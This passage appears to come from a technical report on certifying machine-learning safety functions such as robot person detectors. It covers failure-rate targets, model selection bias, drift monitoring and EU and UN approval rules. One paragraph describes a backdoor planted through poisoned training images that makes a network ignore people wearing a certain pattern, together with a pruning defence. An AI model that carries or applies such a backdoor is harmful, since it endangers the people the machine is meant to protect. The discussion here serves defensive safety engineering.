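Converting these figures to an hourly rate allows a rough comparison with a SIL. If Waymo's cars average 20 miles per hour, they take about 13.6 million hours to drive 271 million miles. Three serious crashes in that time give a rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is numerically in the range for SIL 2.

The comparison doesn't hold, because a SIL limits dangerous failures and most dangerous failures hurt nobody. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian on an empty stretch of pavement has failed without causing a crash. Some of the counted crashes are entirely the fault of other drivers. The figures also describe a complete vehicle with lasers, radar, cameras and remote staff who can advise it. They are good evidence that a system built around learned perception can be safer than the people it replaces, but they provide little evidence of how often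 any one of its networks is wrong.

Field evidence also comes too late to justify the first deployment. Scanlon calls the wait for enough mileage a "natural pause" between the introduction of a technology and the statistical assessment of its safety. People are exposed to the risk during that pause. Waymo uses a separate safety case to decide whether a version is ready, and later checks that decision against crash data.

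### Claims from past use

A robot builder might still hope to use a detector's good record in one factory to justify using it in the next. IEC 61508 allows this kind of argument, which it calls "proven in use". In the 2010 edition, the component must have a restricted and clearly specified function, and its operating records must show that dangerous systematic faults are unlikely enough for the required SIL. The records must cover one specific configuration. If the new conditions of use differ from the old ones, the builder must analyse the possible effects of the differences.

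An annex to Part 7 gives figures for software, based on the same 3/p rule. It uses the strict end of each range, so claiming SIL 2 for continuous operation at 95 per cent confidence requires 30 million hours without a failure. The annex also sets conditions close to those for a test set. Past inputs must have had the same distribution as future ones, the runs must be independent, and every failure must have been detectable.

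Waymo's record would not qualify, because it pools many configurations. For the factory robot, each retraining creates a new configuration, and a new hall changes the input distribution. The requirement to notice every failure is the easiest to overlook. When the detector misses a mechanic and the laser scanner stops the robot anyway, nobody files a report, so the failure is missing from the detector's record.

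The scanner can, however, help produce a reliable record of the detector's performance. The builder can run the detector alongside the scanner without letting it affect the brakes, save the images from every stop, and have reviewers check whether the detector found the person. A hundred robots that each meet ten people an hour have 24,000 encounters a day, so they would collect the 30,000 needed for a limit of 1 in 10,000 in little more than a day, though from far fewer independent people and situations. Collecting the 60 million needed for a limit of 1 in 20 million would take almost seven years, during which the model could not be changed. Even then, the record would include only people the scanner detected, so it would miss a mechanic leaning into the aisle above the scanner's beam.

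## How should the type of model be chosen and justified?

ISO/PAS 8800, the automotive specification for AI safety, requires developers to justify that the AI technology they select can meet the safety requirements, but it doesn't list approved models. In Hawkins's worked example, the stop sign detector for British roads, developers briefly justify choosing the object detector YOLO on the grounds that others have used it successfully in automated driving. That is a good reason to try YOLO, but it doesn't show that YOLO can meet this car's requirements.

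TR 5469 states a mild preference for smaller models. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, developers can train models of several sizes and use the smaller ones if they meet the other objectives, because large models can be too sensitive to their inputs. The text also warns that a highly explainable model sometimes makes worse decisions.

### Seven kinds of model

A linear rule multiplies each measurement by a fixed weight and adds the results. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the pressure exceeds 3 bar, and developers often combine hundreds of trees. A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap on either side. A Gaussian process predicts from similar training examples, and its estimated uncertainty grows as the input moves away from the training data.

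Convolutional networks apply small learned filters across an image or waveform, while transformers relate every part of the input to every other part. Large pretrained models are mostly transformers that another company has trained on huge general datasets, and the builder adapts them to the task.

The tables below compare them in rough terms, since much depends on the task.

| Model | Most accurate on | Data needed | Inspection and proof |
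|---|---|---|---|
| Linear rule | A few measurements with steady effects | Little | Engineers can read it and prove its limits |
| Decision trees | Tables of measurements | Moderate | Easy for one small tree, hard for hundreds |
| SVM | Small sets of measurements | Moderate | Readable only if the boundary is linear |
| Gaussian process | Smooth relationships with few inputs | Little | Assumptions are explicit, single answers less so |
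| Convolutional network | Images and waveforms | Much | Proofs for small networks or small input changes |
| Transformer | Images, language and long sequences | Usually more | Proofs are harder still |
| Large pretrained model | Many tasks, including rare objects | Little for the new task, vast amounts before | Very limited |

| Model | Uncertainty estimate | Response time | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
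| Linear rule | Good if its assumptions hold | Negligible | Unnecessary |
| Decision trees | Coarse | Very short | Seldom necessary |
| SVM | A distance that needs converting into a probability | Grows with the examples it stores | Dropping examples moves the boundary |
| Gaussian process | Built in, but depends on its assumptions | Grows with the training data | Approximations can distort the uncertainty |
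| Convolutional network | Often overconfident | Short on suitable chips | Often necessary, can change rare answers |
| Transformer | Often overconfident | Rises steeply with image size | Often necessary, can change rare answers |
| Large pretrained model | Often overconfident | Often too long for a small onboard computer | Usually necessary, can change rare answers |

Some of these limits rule out a model early. A standard Gaussian process stores a number for every pair of training examples, so 100,000 examples need about 80 gigabytes. In a basic transformer, doubling an image's width and height multiplies the number of comparisons by sixteen. A slow model also lengthens the factory robot's stopping distance.

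Compression deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it can change a model's decisions. The 7.5 million parameters in SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake, take up 30 megabytes at 32 bits each and 7.5 megabytes at 8 bits, but rounding them shifts the model's scores slightly. If a half-hidden person scores 0.449 before compression and 0.446 after it, the score falls below SMIRK's threshold of 0.448, even though average accuracy hardly changes. ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to assess differences between the development computer and the target hardware, so they should run the final test with the compressed model on the chip that will go into the machine.

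### Missed faults on a power line

Protective relays disconnect a power line when a short circuit or similar fault occurs. *Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026) compares four fault detectors on 9,022 simulated faults on a 90-kilovolt line. Each one-second episode contains 48 voltage and current signals.

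Two of the four detectors, logistic regression (a linear rule that outputs a probability) and a set of up to 300 boosted trees, received the same 304 hand-designed features, such as peak current. The third, a small convolutional network, received the raw waveforms. The fourth was a simple conventional calculation of how unbalanced the currents in the three phases are.

Each decision uses 20 milliseconds of signal. In testing, the detectors made a decision every 2.5 milliseconds, so neighbouring inputs shared seven eighths of their data. The researchers therefore kept each episode whole when they split the data. They used separate episodes to set each detector's threshold, choosing the threshold that missed the fewest faults while allowing false trips in at most 1 in 1,000 decisions. The AUC in the table is the probability that a detector scores a random faulty input above a random normal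 one.

| Detector | AUC | Missed during the fault | Missed at onset | Faults with no trip in 40 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.99999 | 0.007% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Convolutional network | 0.9997 | 0.008% | 10.8% | 0% |
| Logistic regression | 0.9993 | 1.99% | 29.3% | 0.23% |
| Current unbalance | 0.970 | 38.3% | 99.97% | 25.5% |

The three learned detectors have almost the same AUC, but logistic regression missed about 280 times as many decisions during a fault as the trees did. Both used the same features, so the linear form of logistic regression is the likely cause. The neural network did no better than the trees here, and missed five times as many fault onsets.

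The order also depends on how many false trips the builder allows:

| False trips allowed | Trees miss | Network misses | Logistic regression misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.007% | 0.008% | 1.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.195% | 0.039% | 16.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.58% | 3.13% | 45.9% |

The last row is uncertain because the researchers set its thresholds on data with at most three false trips. But a builder clearly has to fix the limit before comparing models. Even the loosest limit is less favourable to the operator than it sounds, because at 400 decisions a second, between 11 and 19 per cent of episodes contained a false trip after the fault had cleared.

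The unbalance calculation was by far the worst detector, but an engineer could have predicted its failures from the formula. It missed the fault in 98.6 per cent of decisions during balanced three-phase faults. The learned detectors missed more faults when the electrical resistance of the fault was high, but the study contains no equally simple explanation for their errors.

By the zero-failure rule, tripping on all of roughly 9,000 faults shows a failure rate below about 1 in 3,000. That figure applies to simulated faults with perfectly synchronised measurements, and to several models trained on different parts of the data rather than a single model that a utility would install. The data also contains no harmless disturbances that might cause false trips, such as switching on a transformer. Oelhaf and colleagues say the results don't show that the method is ready for deployment, and that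 the unbalance detector isn't a complete conventional relay.

### Readable rules for a chemical reactor

In Amblard, Groll and colleagues (2026), *Failure Detection in Chemical Processes Using Symbolic Machine Learning*, a simple kind of model did better. The process studied makes flammable ethylene oxide in a reaction that releases heat and can run out of control. Detailed records of real failures are scarce, so the researchers simulated 125 runs of each failure. A symbolic learning program then searched for short written rules that identify the failure from sensor readings taken six seconds after the failure began.

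They compared the rules with an SVM, a small neural network and three kinds of tree ensemble. The figures are average AUCs:

| Task | Rules | Best trees | SVM | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six failures, usual plant sensors | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Ten failures, usual plant sensors | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Six failures, two sensors | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Six failures, all recorded variables | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

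The rules performed best when few sensors were available, while the trees performed best when the models could use everything the simulator recorded. Simplicity was not an advantage in itself, since reducing the depth of the trees in one ensemble from 15 tests to 4 lowered its average AUC by about 0.1.

The rules' lead of 0.03 may be partly due to chance, because each failure had only about 15 test runs by default. Two entries with apparently identical settings give 0.82 and 0.86 for the hardest failure to detect, and the rules' average was lower with 125 runs per failure than with 10. None of the scores is close to what a safety function needs. The unbalance detector on the power line had an AUC of 0.97 but still missed 38 per cent of decisions once false trips were limited. Amblard and colleagues propose the rules as advice for plant operators.

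The better argument for the rules is that people can find their mistakes. One rule reports a stuck cooling-water valve when a certain temperature is between 165 and 166 °C. A chemist will notice that this rule gives no warning at 170 °C. The narrow range probably comes from the simulated runs, and the chemist can correct it before anyone installs the rule. No one could realistically find a similar gap by reading hundreds of deep trees. Readable rules can still be wrong, and the researchers describe some of their learned rules about the plant's general behaviour as misleading.

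### Why the winner looks too good

In Hawkins, developers train many candidate models and compare them on the same internal test data. This inflates the selected model's score, even if nobody does anything wrong.

Suppose 100 detectors each miss 1 per cent of people, and developers test them all on the same 1,000 encounters. On average, a detector misses ten people. If their errors are independent, the best of ten misses between five and six on average, and the best of 100 misses about three, so it appears to miss 0.3 per cent of people when it really misses 1 per cent. Similar networks share many errors, which makes the effect smaller in practice. *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (2023) found that the bias from selecting the best-scoring model was negligible with two candidates but grew with their number.

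The comparison can also pick the wrong model. If one of the 100 detectors has a true miss rate of only 0.5 per cent, it will get the best score outright only about one time in six, because at least one of the other 99 will usually match or beat it by chance. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) uses the term "overtuning" for aggressive tuning that selects settings that do worse on new data.

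The simplest remedy is a separate final test set. On 1,000 new encounters, we would again expect the winner to miss ten people. Hawkins includes such a test, with verification data from people who had no part in development.

If no fresh data is available, developers can correct for the number of candidates. With three misses in 1,000, the usual 95 per cent upper limit is 0.78 per cent, which is below the true rate. To be 95 per cent sure that the limits for all 100 candidates hold at once, developers need 99.95 per cent confidence in each, which raises the limit to about 1.4 per cent. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) describes a less conservative correction that focuses on the leading candidates.

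Hawkins's final choice is a "Pareto optimal" model, meaning that no other candidate has both fewer missed signs and fewer false detections. Several candidates usually qualify, so someone has to decide how many false detections are as bad as one missed sign. The developers plot mean average precision, but that score doesn't show how to weigh the two kinds of error.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

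A final test set gives an unbiased estimate of a model's average error, but two models with the same average can miss different people. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 people in a test set are kneeling. One detector misses 1 per cent of people in any posture. Another detects everyone who is upright but misses all ten who kneel. Both miss 1 per cent of people in the test. In a repair bay where three people in ten kneel, the first would still miss 1 per cent, but the second would miss 30 per cent.

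*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) showed that such differences can arise by accident. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the training examples. The models did equally well on ordinary test data, but their results diverged in tests of particular behaviour. The researchers found this in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. They call it underspecification, because the training data and the average score don't determine which of many models the developer gets.

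Later work calls the group of equally good models a Rashomon set. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines it as all models whose test error is within a chosen tolerance of a reference model's. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that members of the set can give the same patient different diagnoses. They can also reach the same answer from different features, according to *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), so agreement on one test image doesn't guarantee agreement on the next.

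D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests for every behaviour that the average score doesn't guarantee. Developers can measure performance separately for each group, change the conditions, or alter one image and see whether the answer changes. For the robot, they could train the chosen network ten times with different seeds and test each version separately on kneeling people. If some versions find nearly everyone and others don't, the training data doesn't determine whether the network learns to detect kneeling people, and adding more images of them is probably better than keeping the version that happened to score best. Any version they do keep needs a new test with kneeling people, since choosing by the stress test inflates that score too.

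*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) presents methods for reducing disagreement between models, for example by finding pairs that disagree around an input and correcting their biases there. The methods kept accuracy competitive. In a safety function, though, disagreement can be a useful warning, and agreement does not show that the models are right, because they may all overlook the same mechanic.

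### What an explanation can prove

Developers would depend less on tests if they could see why a model gives its answers. Explanation methods show some of this, but they often don't provide the kind of evidence that a safety case needs.

*Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) derives 19 criteria for explanations from ISO/PAS 8800 and three other documents. To identify hazards, for instance, engineers need a chain of causes that leads from a condition such as glare, through an error in the model, to dangerous behaviour by the car. SHAP, the method that driving researchers use most, ranks input features by their influence, and even a well-calculated ranking doesn't provide that chain. In one of the paper's examples, a change in brightness caused the failure, but SHAP ranked brightness eighth. Heat maps did worse than SHAP, failing 14 of the 19 criteria.

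Causal models, which represent causes and effects as a network of arrows, failed none of the criteria. But the scoring favours them, because it depends only on whether a method produces the right type of output. A diagram whose arrows are all wrong would score just as well. The researchers, who work at NVIDIA, also acknowledge that they chose a strict reading of "causal" and that other readings would produce more neutral criteria.

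In their own trial, they disturbed 1,996 recorded driving clips in seven ways. The causal model linked only three of the disturbances to changes in the car's planned path, leaving out fog, rain, motion blur and blocked sensors. Comparing the disturbed clips with the clean ones showed that all seven had an effect. A simple experiment like this is often better evidence than a causal model.

TR 5469 also warns that an explanation drawn from a network's middle layers can't by itself justify safe behaviour, because unexplained processing in other layers may invalidate it. The Bureau of Indian Standards text suggests a more promising use of explanations, in which people extract knowledge from a model and rewrite it as conventional software. Reviewers can then check the software instead of having to trust the explanation.

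### Should the simplest adequate model win?

Choosing the simplest model that meets the target makes it easier to check behaviour that tests can't cover. For example, engineers can work out what a short rule will do at temperatures that never occurred in the data. They may be able to prove limits on a small network's outputs, as with ACAS Xu. A model that people can fully analyse may also belong to technology class I, where existing safety standards apply.

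The reply is that people get hurt by errors, whatever the model looks like inside. Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, propose choosing the model with the lowest expected harm:

expected harm = Σ P(s) × P(o | s) × harm(s, o)

The sum runs over every situation *s* and every output *o*. The same calculation applies to existing practice, since human inspectors and simple rules also make mistakes. ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") is the British principle that people must reduce a risk until further reduction would be disproportionate.

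Their example is the inspection of X-ray images of welds. A convolutional network sorts the images by type of defect, and in the hybrid option an inspector checks those that it marks as cracked or incompletely welded through. These are the expected costs per image, including repairs and later failures:

| True condition | Inspector | Network | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | £350 | £93 | £44 |
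| Cracked | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porous | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Not welded through | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

If the three defects are equally common, the hybrid is cheapest when more than about 84.5 per cent of the welds are sound. The network recognised all 60 test images of welds that didn't go right through, but because the data are scarce, the calculation sensibly assumes that the network will pass 1 in 64 such welds as sound.

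The example is weaker support for opaque models than it seems. Di Francesco and colleagues assume that the inspector never makes a mistake, so the hybrid can't prevent any additional failures, and its only benefit is saving inspection fees. If inspectors made mistakes, as real ones do, the network might also prevent harm. The method allows for that, but the published figures don't show it.

The power line example supports the reply better. A utility that insisted on logistic regression because engineers can read its 304 weights would have about 280 times as many missed decisions as with the trees. Being able to read the weights can hardly make up for that, and few people could predict their combined effect anyway.

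A sensible justification would report how the simple and complex models perform under the same limit on false alarms. If the simple model meets the safety target by a margin that the test can demonstrate, the builder should normally choose it, because a small advantage for the complex model may disappear in untested conditions. If only the complex model meets the target, the builder has a reason to use it or to look for better sensors. Builders seldom have a real choice when the task is recognising people in camera images, because no short rule on pixels performs nearly as well as a complex model.

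### Models with unknown training data

Developers rarely train an image network from scratch. Hawkins's developers begin with a network from an automated truck and continue training it on road signs, which saves time and computation. They argue that the two vehicles meet similar scenes. But they check only the German sign images against their data requirements, and say nothing about the data used to train the truck's network.

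A large pretrained model can be the most accurate choice, as it was in the traffic sign tests described earlier, but the builder often can't inspect the original training data. Without access, nobody can trace the original images to a safety requirement or check their labels. If those images included the public benchmark that the builder uses for testing, the score will be too high. The builder can avoid this by testing on new recordings from its own halls, made after the supplier finished training.

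Two detectors adapted from the same pretrained model may both inherit its blind spots, even if separate teams adapted them, so a builder can't assume they are independent channels.

The zero-failure rule doesn't require knowing how a model was trained, so it applies equally to a pretrained detector whose training data is unknown.

A saboteur who plants altered images in the training data can teach a network to ignore anyone who wears a certain pattern. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, such a network can behave correctly on normal test data. A random sample of encounters will almost never contain the pattern, but an attacker can display it at any time. The text suggests removing neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs and retraining briefly on protected data. That reduces the danger, but the builder can't test for a pattern that only the attacker knows. Where sabotage is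 a realistic threat, an opaque model of unknown origin shouldn't be the only thing that can stop the machine.

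## Who approves a learned safety function, and what happens when it changes?

Many machines can be used next to people without anyone outside the manufacturer approving their safety functions. Whether outside approval is required depends on the product, the country and, for learned functions in the European Union, a term that the law doesn't define.

### Standard, certificate and legal approval

A standard is a document that sets out requirements experts have agreed on. Following the standard IEC 61508 is voluntary unless a law, contract or insurer requires it. A certificate is a testing company's statement that a particular item meets a particular standard. A legal approval is an authority's permission to sell or use a product.

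The CE mark is the manufacturer's own declaration that a machine meets European law, and for most machines no authority checks this before the sale. If manufacturers follow a harmonised standard, meaning one that the EU has listed for this purpose, their machine is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. They may choose another method, but then they have to show that it is good enough. A robot can therefore be lawful without any certificate, and using a certified scanner does not guarantee that the robot as a whole complies.

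### Machines in the European Union

As of December 2026, machines in the European Union still fall under a directive from 2006. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces it on 20 January 2027. The regulation requires a notified body, a testing organisation authorised by a member state, to assess some products.

| Product | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Safety component with "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" | A notified body |
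| Machine with such a system built in | A notified body, for that system only |
| Other devices that detect people | The manufacturer if harmonised standards cover all relevant requirements, otherwise a notified body |
| Machines not on the Regulation's list, including most mobile robots | The manufacturer |

The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". On an ordinary reading, a person detector with frozen parameters doesn't evolve, so it falls outside the first two rows. The Regulation's wording supports this, because it requires manufacturers to consider hazards that may arise after the sale from an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour. Intertek (2025), which sells testing and certification, instead counts training as the evolution, so most components based on machine learning would probably fall under the stricter rules.

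Intertek's reading fits the law's purpose better than it fits the law's wording. The EU's reasons for putting a risky product on the strict list include a lack of harmonised standards and uncertain methods for assessing its risks. Both apply to a frozen network. The Regulation also forbids machines to change their own settings or rules, even while learning, where this could create a hazard, so a strict list that covered only models that keep learning would contain few lawful products.

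The dispute matters most for detectors that robot builders develop themselves. A supplier that separately sells a person detector with frozen weights will probably need a notified body on either reading, because existing harmonised standards weren't written for trained networks. But the third row arguably covers only components sold separately. On that narrow reading, a builder could do its own assessment of a detector it developed for its own robot, even though the same network would need a notified body if it were bought from a supplier.

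The official guidance that could settle this isn't ready. *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page from IBF Solutions, which sells compliance software, reports that the European Commission published four chapters of its guide in November 2026, none of them about AI. As of October, the drafting group hadn't fully agreed on the text about AI safety functions. The finished guide won't be legally binding.

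The Regulation also requires machines to log each version of safety software installed after the sale and to keep that record for five years after the upload. If a machine's behaviour counts as self-evolving, it must also record data on its safety decisions and keep it for a year. An investigator could then find out which version of the detector was running when the robot hit someone, and perhaps what it detected.

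### The AI Act after the July 2026 amendment

The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" AI systems, including many that serve as safety components in products. Machinery would have had to meet both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where the high-risk duties don't apply directly. It also postponed those duties for other products to 2 August 2028.

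The duties for machinery will come through the Machinery Regulation instead. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the new text, which requires the Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to that regulation. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, monitoring after the sale and reporting serious incidents, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, the German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, notes that this amendment came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

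For about 18 months, the Machinery Regulation will apply without these additions. Its general requirements still forbid a control system whose errors lead to hazardous situations, but they don't specify what training data or test results would be enough.

The undefined term "self-evolving" also affects how the AI Act applies. Under the Act, a safety component in a product is high-risk only if the product needs an outside assessment. If a frozen detector doesn't count as self-evolving and its builder may assess it alone, the new AI requirements may never apply to it. That would be odd, since nearly all the learned detectors that engineers propose for safety functions are frozen.

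The amendment also narrows the term "safety component". A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that serves only convenience or performance doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger people. The factory robot's person detector clearly qualifies. The route planner is harder to classify, because a bad route makes the scanner stop the robot more often.

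### Automated vehicles

Cars need approval before sale in Europe, and the rules for driverless ones are about to change. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted regulations for fully autonomous driving. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) calls them the first global regulations of this kind. The forum voted twice because two international agreements govern vehicle rules.

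UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement with 62 parties. Countries that apply it will accept each other's vehicles without further checks, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. It is not yet in force, because under the notice of 30 July (United Nations, 2026) the parties have six months to object. The regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them, at least 13, do so. That is unlikely after a unanimous vote, so the rules should take effect at the end of January 2027. The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

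The central requirement of the UN rules, as quoted in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, is that the system must drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". The rules don't set a permitted failure rate for a network. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that manufacturers must present a safety case instead of meeting a single performance figure. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, describes an approval that relies more on this case, the company's safety management and monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail tests.

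This is a sensible way to approve a system too complex for a short list of tests, but it leaves much to the authority's judgement because nobody records how often a careful and competent driver crashes. Two authorities could assess the same safety case differently, and the other countries would have to accept the more lenient decision.

The United States belongs to the 1998 agreement, not the 1958 one. Under the 1998 agreement, a country that votes for a regulation has to consider adopting it but doesn't have to adopt it. American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the road safety regulator NHTSA acts when it finds a defect. States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads. NHTSA takes part in UN workshops on applying the new rules, and GlobalAutoRegs lists an NHTSA paper from October 2026 whose potential chapters include safety cases and monitoring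 after deployment.

No federal agency approves factory robots before they are sold either. Employers have to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards, and customers and insurers often insist on compliance with voluntary robot standards. An American builder could therefore legally sell a robot whose only protective stop depends on a neural network, though few buyers would want the liability.

### What has been certified so far?

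Suppliers often put "AI" and "certified" in the same sentence, so it is worth checking which part the certificate covers.

| Product | Function | Level | What the certificate or approval covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonair's 3D ultrasonic sensor | Detecting people and objects around a robot | Designed for SIL 2 and PL d | A sensor that locates objects by their echoes |
| SICK's safeVisionary2 camera | Monitoring a three-dimensional zone | PL c | A camera that times reflected light |
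| Pepperl+Fuchs' floor-code camera | Confirming a truck's position | SIL 3 or PL e | Reading printed codes |
| Mercedes' Drive Pilot | Driving in slow motorway traffic | Legal approval, no SIL | The complete driving system |

The 2026 certification of Sonair's sensor is poor evidence that assessors accept learned safety functions, because there is no sign that the certificate covers a trained model. The sensor's basic measurement doesn't need learning. Software calculates an object's direction from the slight differences in when its echo reaches each receiver. Sonar used this method, called beamforming, long before neural networks were common. Sonair also mentions object recognition algorithms in its publicity, but these could be trained or hand-written.

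Drive Pilot is the only product in the table that almost certainly includes trained networks. The German authority approved it in 2021 under an earlier UN regulation for automated lane keeping. This shows a regulator can accept a vehicle containing learned perception, alongside other sensors and a driver who must take over on request. The approval doesn't assign a failure rate to the networks.

Chipmakers also sell certified processors for running neural networks, but these certificates cover only the hardware and sometimes its system software. There seems to be no public certificate, at any SIL or PL, for a function that relies on a trained network to detect people. Confidential certificates may exist. A buyer who hears of one should ask to see exactly which item, software version and conditions of use it covers.

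### Four changes after approval

An approval or certificate applies to a particular design under stated conditions, and neither stays the same for long.

| Change | What can go wrong | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New camera | Different colours, noise or delay shift the detector's scores | The detector and its threshold with the new camera, and the stopping distance |
| New factory hall | Rare scenes become common | A random sample of encounters there, plus staged versions of the hall's own hazards |
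| Slow drift | Misses increase although nobody has changed the machine | Recent encounters, against the original limit |
| Retrained model | The new model misses people whom the old one found | Everything that depends on the model, using fresh data |

If a replacement camera delivers images later than the old one, the robot needs more room to stop.

Moving the robot to another hall usually doesn't change its legal status, because the manufacturer's declaration covers every hall within the stated intended use. If the detector hasn't been tested for the new hall's conditions, the operator's workplace risk assessment is then the only check that protects the people there. Manufacturers can prevent this by listing the tested conditions in the instructions, including postures and work clothes.

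Under the Machinery Regulation, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" takes on the manufacturer's duties, but this rule fits learned components badly. A change is substantial only if the manufacturer didn't plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The risk must also require new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or measures to improve stability or strength. Suppose an operator retrains the detector without permission and it begins to miss kneeling mechanics. If restoring the old model is enough to fix this, the change arguably doesn't count as substantial.

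A manufacturer's own updates are planned, so they don't count either. But if a notified body has examined the design, the usual EU procedure requires the manufacturer to report any change that may affect compliance and have it approved. For vehicles, a UN guidance document on AI listed by GlobalAutoRegs recommends that updates not significantly change certified functions without renewed certification. None of these rules gives a figure for how much a network can change before the change is significant.

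### Detecting drift

The monitors in the robot's safety loop react to single images within seconds. Drift develops over weeks or months, and a builder can detect it only by comparing many encounters.

One method compares inputs and needs no labels. Developers sort images into groups, such as dark, normal and bright, and compare each group's share at approval (*q*) with its share now (*p*). A common measure is the population stability index:

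PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p / q)

Suppose that at approval 20 per cent of images were dark, 60 per cent normal and 20 per cent bright, and that in December the shares are 40, 50 and 10 per cent. The index is 0.139 + 0.018 + 0.069, or about 0.23. By a rule of thumb from credit scoring, values below 0.1 mean little change and values above 0.25 mean a large one. The result is close to the upper threshold, so someone should investigate the change.

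The index can barely rise for the changes that matter most. If people kneeling in dark overalls go from 0.1 to 1 per cent of encounters, the index calculated for two groups, these people and everyone else, is only 0.02, which counts as little change under the rule of thumb. Yet a detector that misses every such person now fails ten times as often. Monitoring would help only if developers had already known about this group and set a separate, much stricter limit for it.

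Monitoring should always compare new data with the data from the approval. A monitor that compares each month with the previous one may never raise an alarm, because each monthly change is small.

Measuring the errors themselves is better, and reviewers can do this by continuing to check the detector against the certified scanner's stops. If a hundred robots together have 24,000 encounters a day and the detector missed 1 in 10,000 at approval, the builder would expect about 17 misses a week. An alarm set at 29 misses in a week would go off by chance about once every four or five years if the miss rate stayed the same. If the rate doubled, the alarm would have about a four-in-five chance of going off within the first week.

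An operator with a single robot would need a hundred weeks to collect the same evidence. Small operators therefore depend on the manufacturer to pool their data, and pooling can hide a problem that exists in only one hall.

### Why retraining can break what worked

If developers continue training a detector only on new pictures of kneeling people, it can get worse at finding people with ladders, because the network uses the same parameters for both. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Mixing old images into the training reduces it, but even a network trained from scratch on all the images can miss different people than the previous network did, as can happen when only the random seed changes.

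An improved average can hide this. Suppose the old model misses 100 of 10,000 people in a test and the new one misses 80. The new model may have found 60 of the people whom the old one missed, while missing 40 whom the old one found:

100 − 60 + 40 = 80

Those 40 people were safe before the update. The update has made the robot more dangerous if most of them were crouching in its path and the 60 newly found people were at the far end of the hall.

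Developers should therefore compare the two models person by person, and separately for each hazardous scene. Repeating the old tests helps find where the new model does worse, but developers need a fresh test set to show that it meets the limit. They also need to check the confidence threshold and any anomaly filter, since both were tuned to the old model's outputs or training data.

### Approving changes in advance

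A full assessment of every update would discourage useful corrections. The assessor could instead approve a plan for future changes along with the original model. American medical device law already allows this. The manufacturer describes which changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. It can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

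Under a similar rule in the AI Act, changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial modifications if the provider specified them at the first assessment. The Commission doesn't have to carry this rule over to machinery.

For the factory robot, a plan could allow developers to retrain the same type of network with new images from halls that the approval already covers. The plan would specify the tests, the pass marks, the number of attempts and the conditions for returning to the old version. A new camera or a hall where the work is different would need a new assessment.

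The plan also has to account for inadequate models passing by chance, because monthly updates give them twelve opportunities a year. To keep the total chance of this at 5 per cent over the year, each test needs about 5.5/p encounters without a miss instead of 3/p, where p is the highest acceptable miss rate. For a limit of 1 missed person in 10,000, that is 55,000 encounters, which a fleet of a hundred robots collects in a little over two days. If the limit is 1 in 20 million, as derived earlier for a detector that the protective stop depends on, the same fleet would need more than twelve years to test each monthly update.

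Advance approval is therefore practical only for a learned component whose limit is fairly lenient because other safeguards provide most of the protection. No plan can allow both frequent updates and direct statistical proof at PL d.

### A recall without a workshop visit

In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 robotaxis in the United States because they could drive past stopped school buses with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. Waymo attributed this to its driving software, though the fault was not necessarily in a trained network. The remedy was a software update, which Waymo finished installing in November, before the recall became official. American law calls this a recall even though no car had to visit a workshop.

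The school district in Austin, Texas, nevertheless reported further violations after the update. Waymo could change every car within days, but showing that the change worked takes longer. Suppose the company wanted to show that its cars now passed fewer than 1 in 5,000 stopped buses. By the zero-failure rule, the cars would have to meet 15,000 stopped buses without passing one. Simulation and staged tests can shorten the wait, but they may leave out the circumstances that caused the fault.

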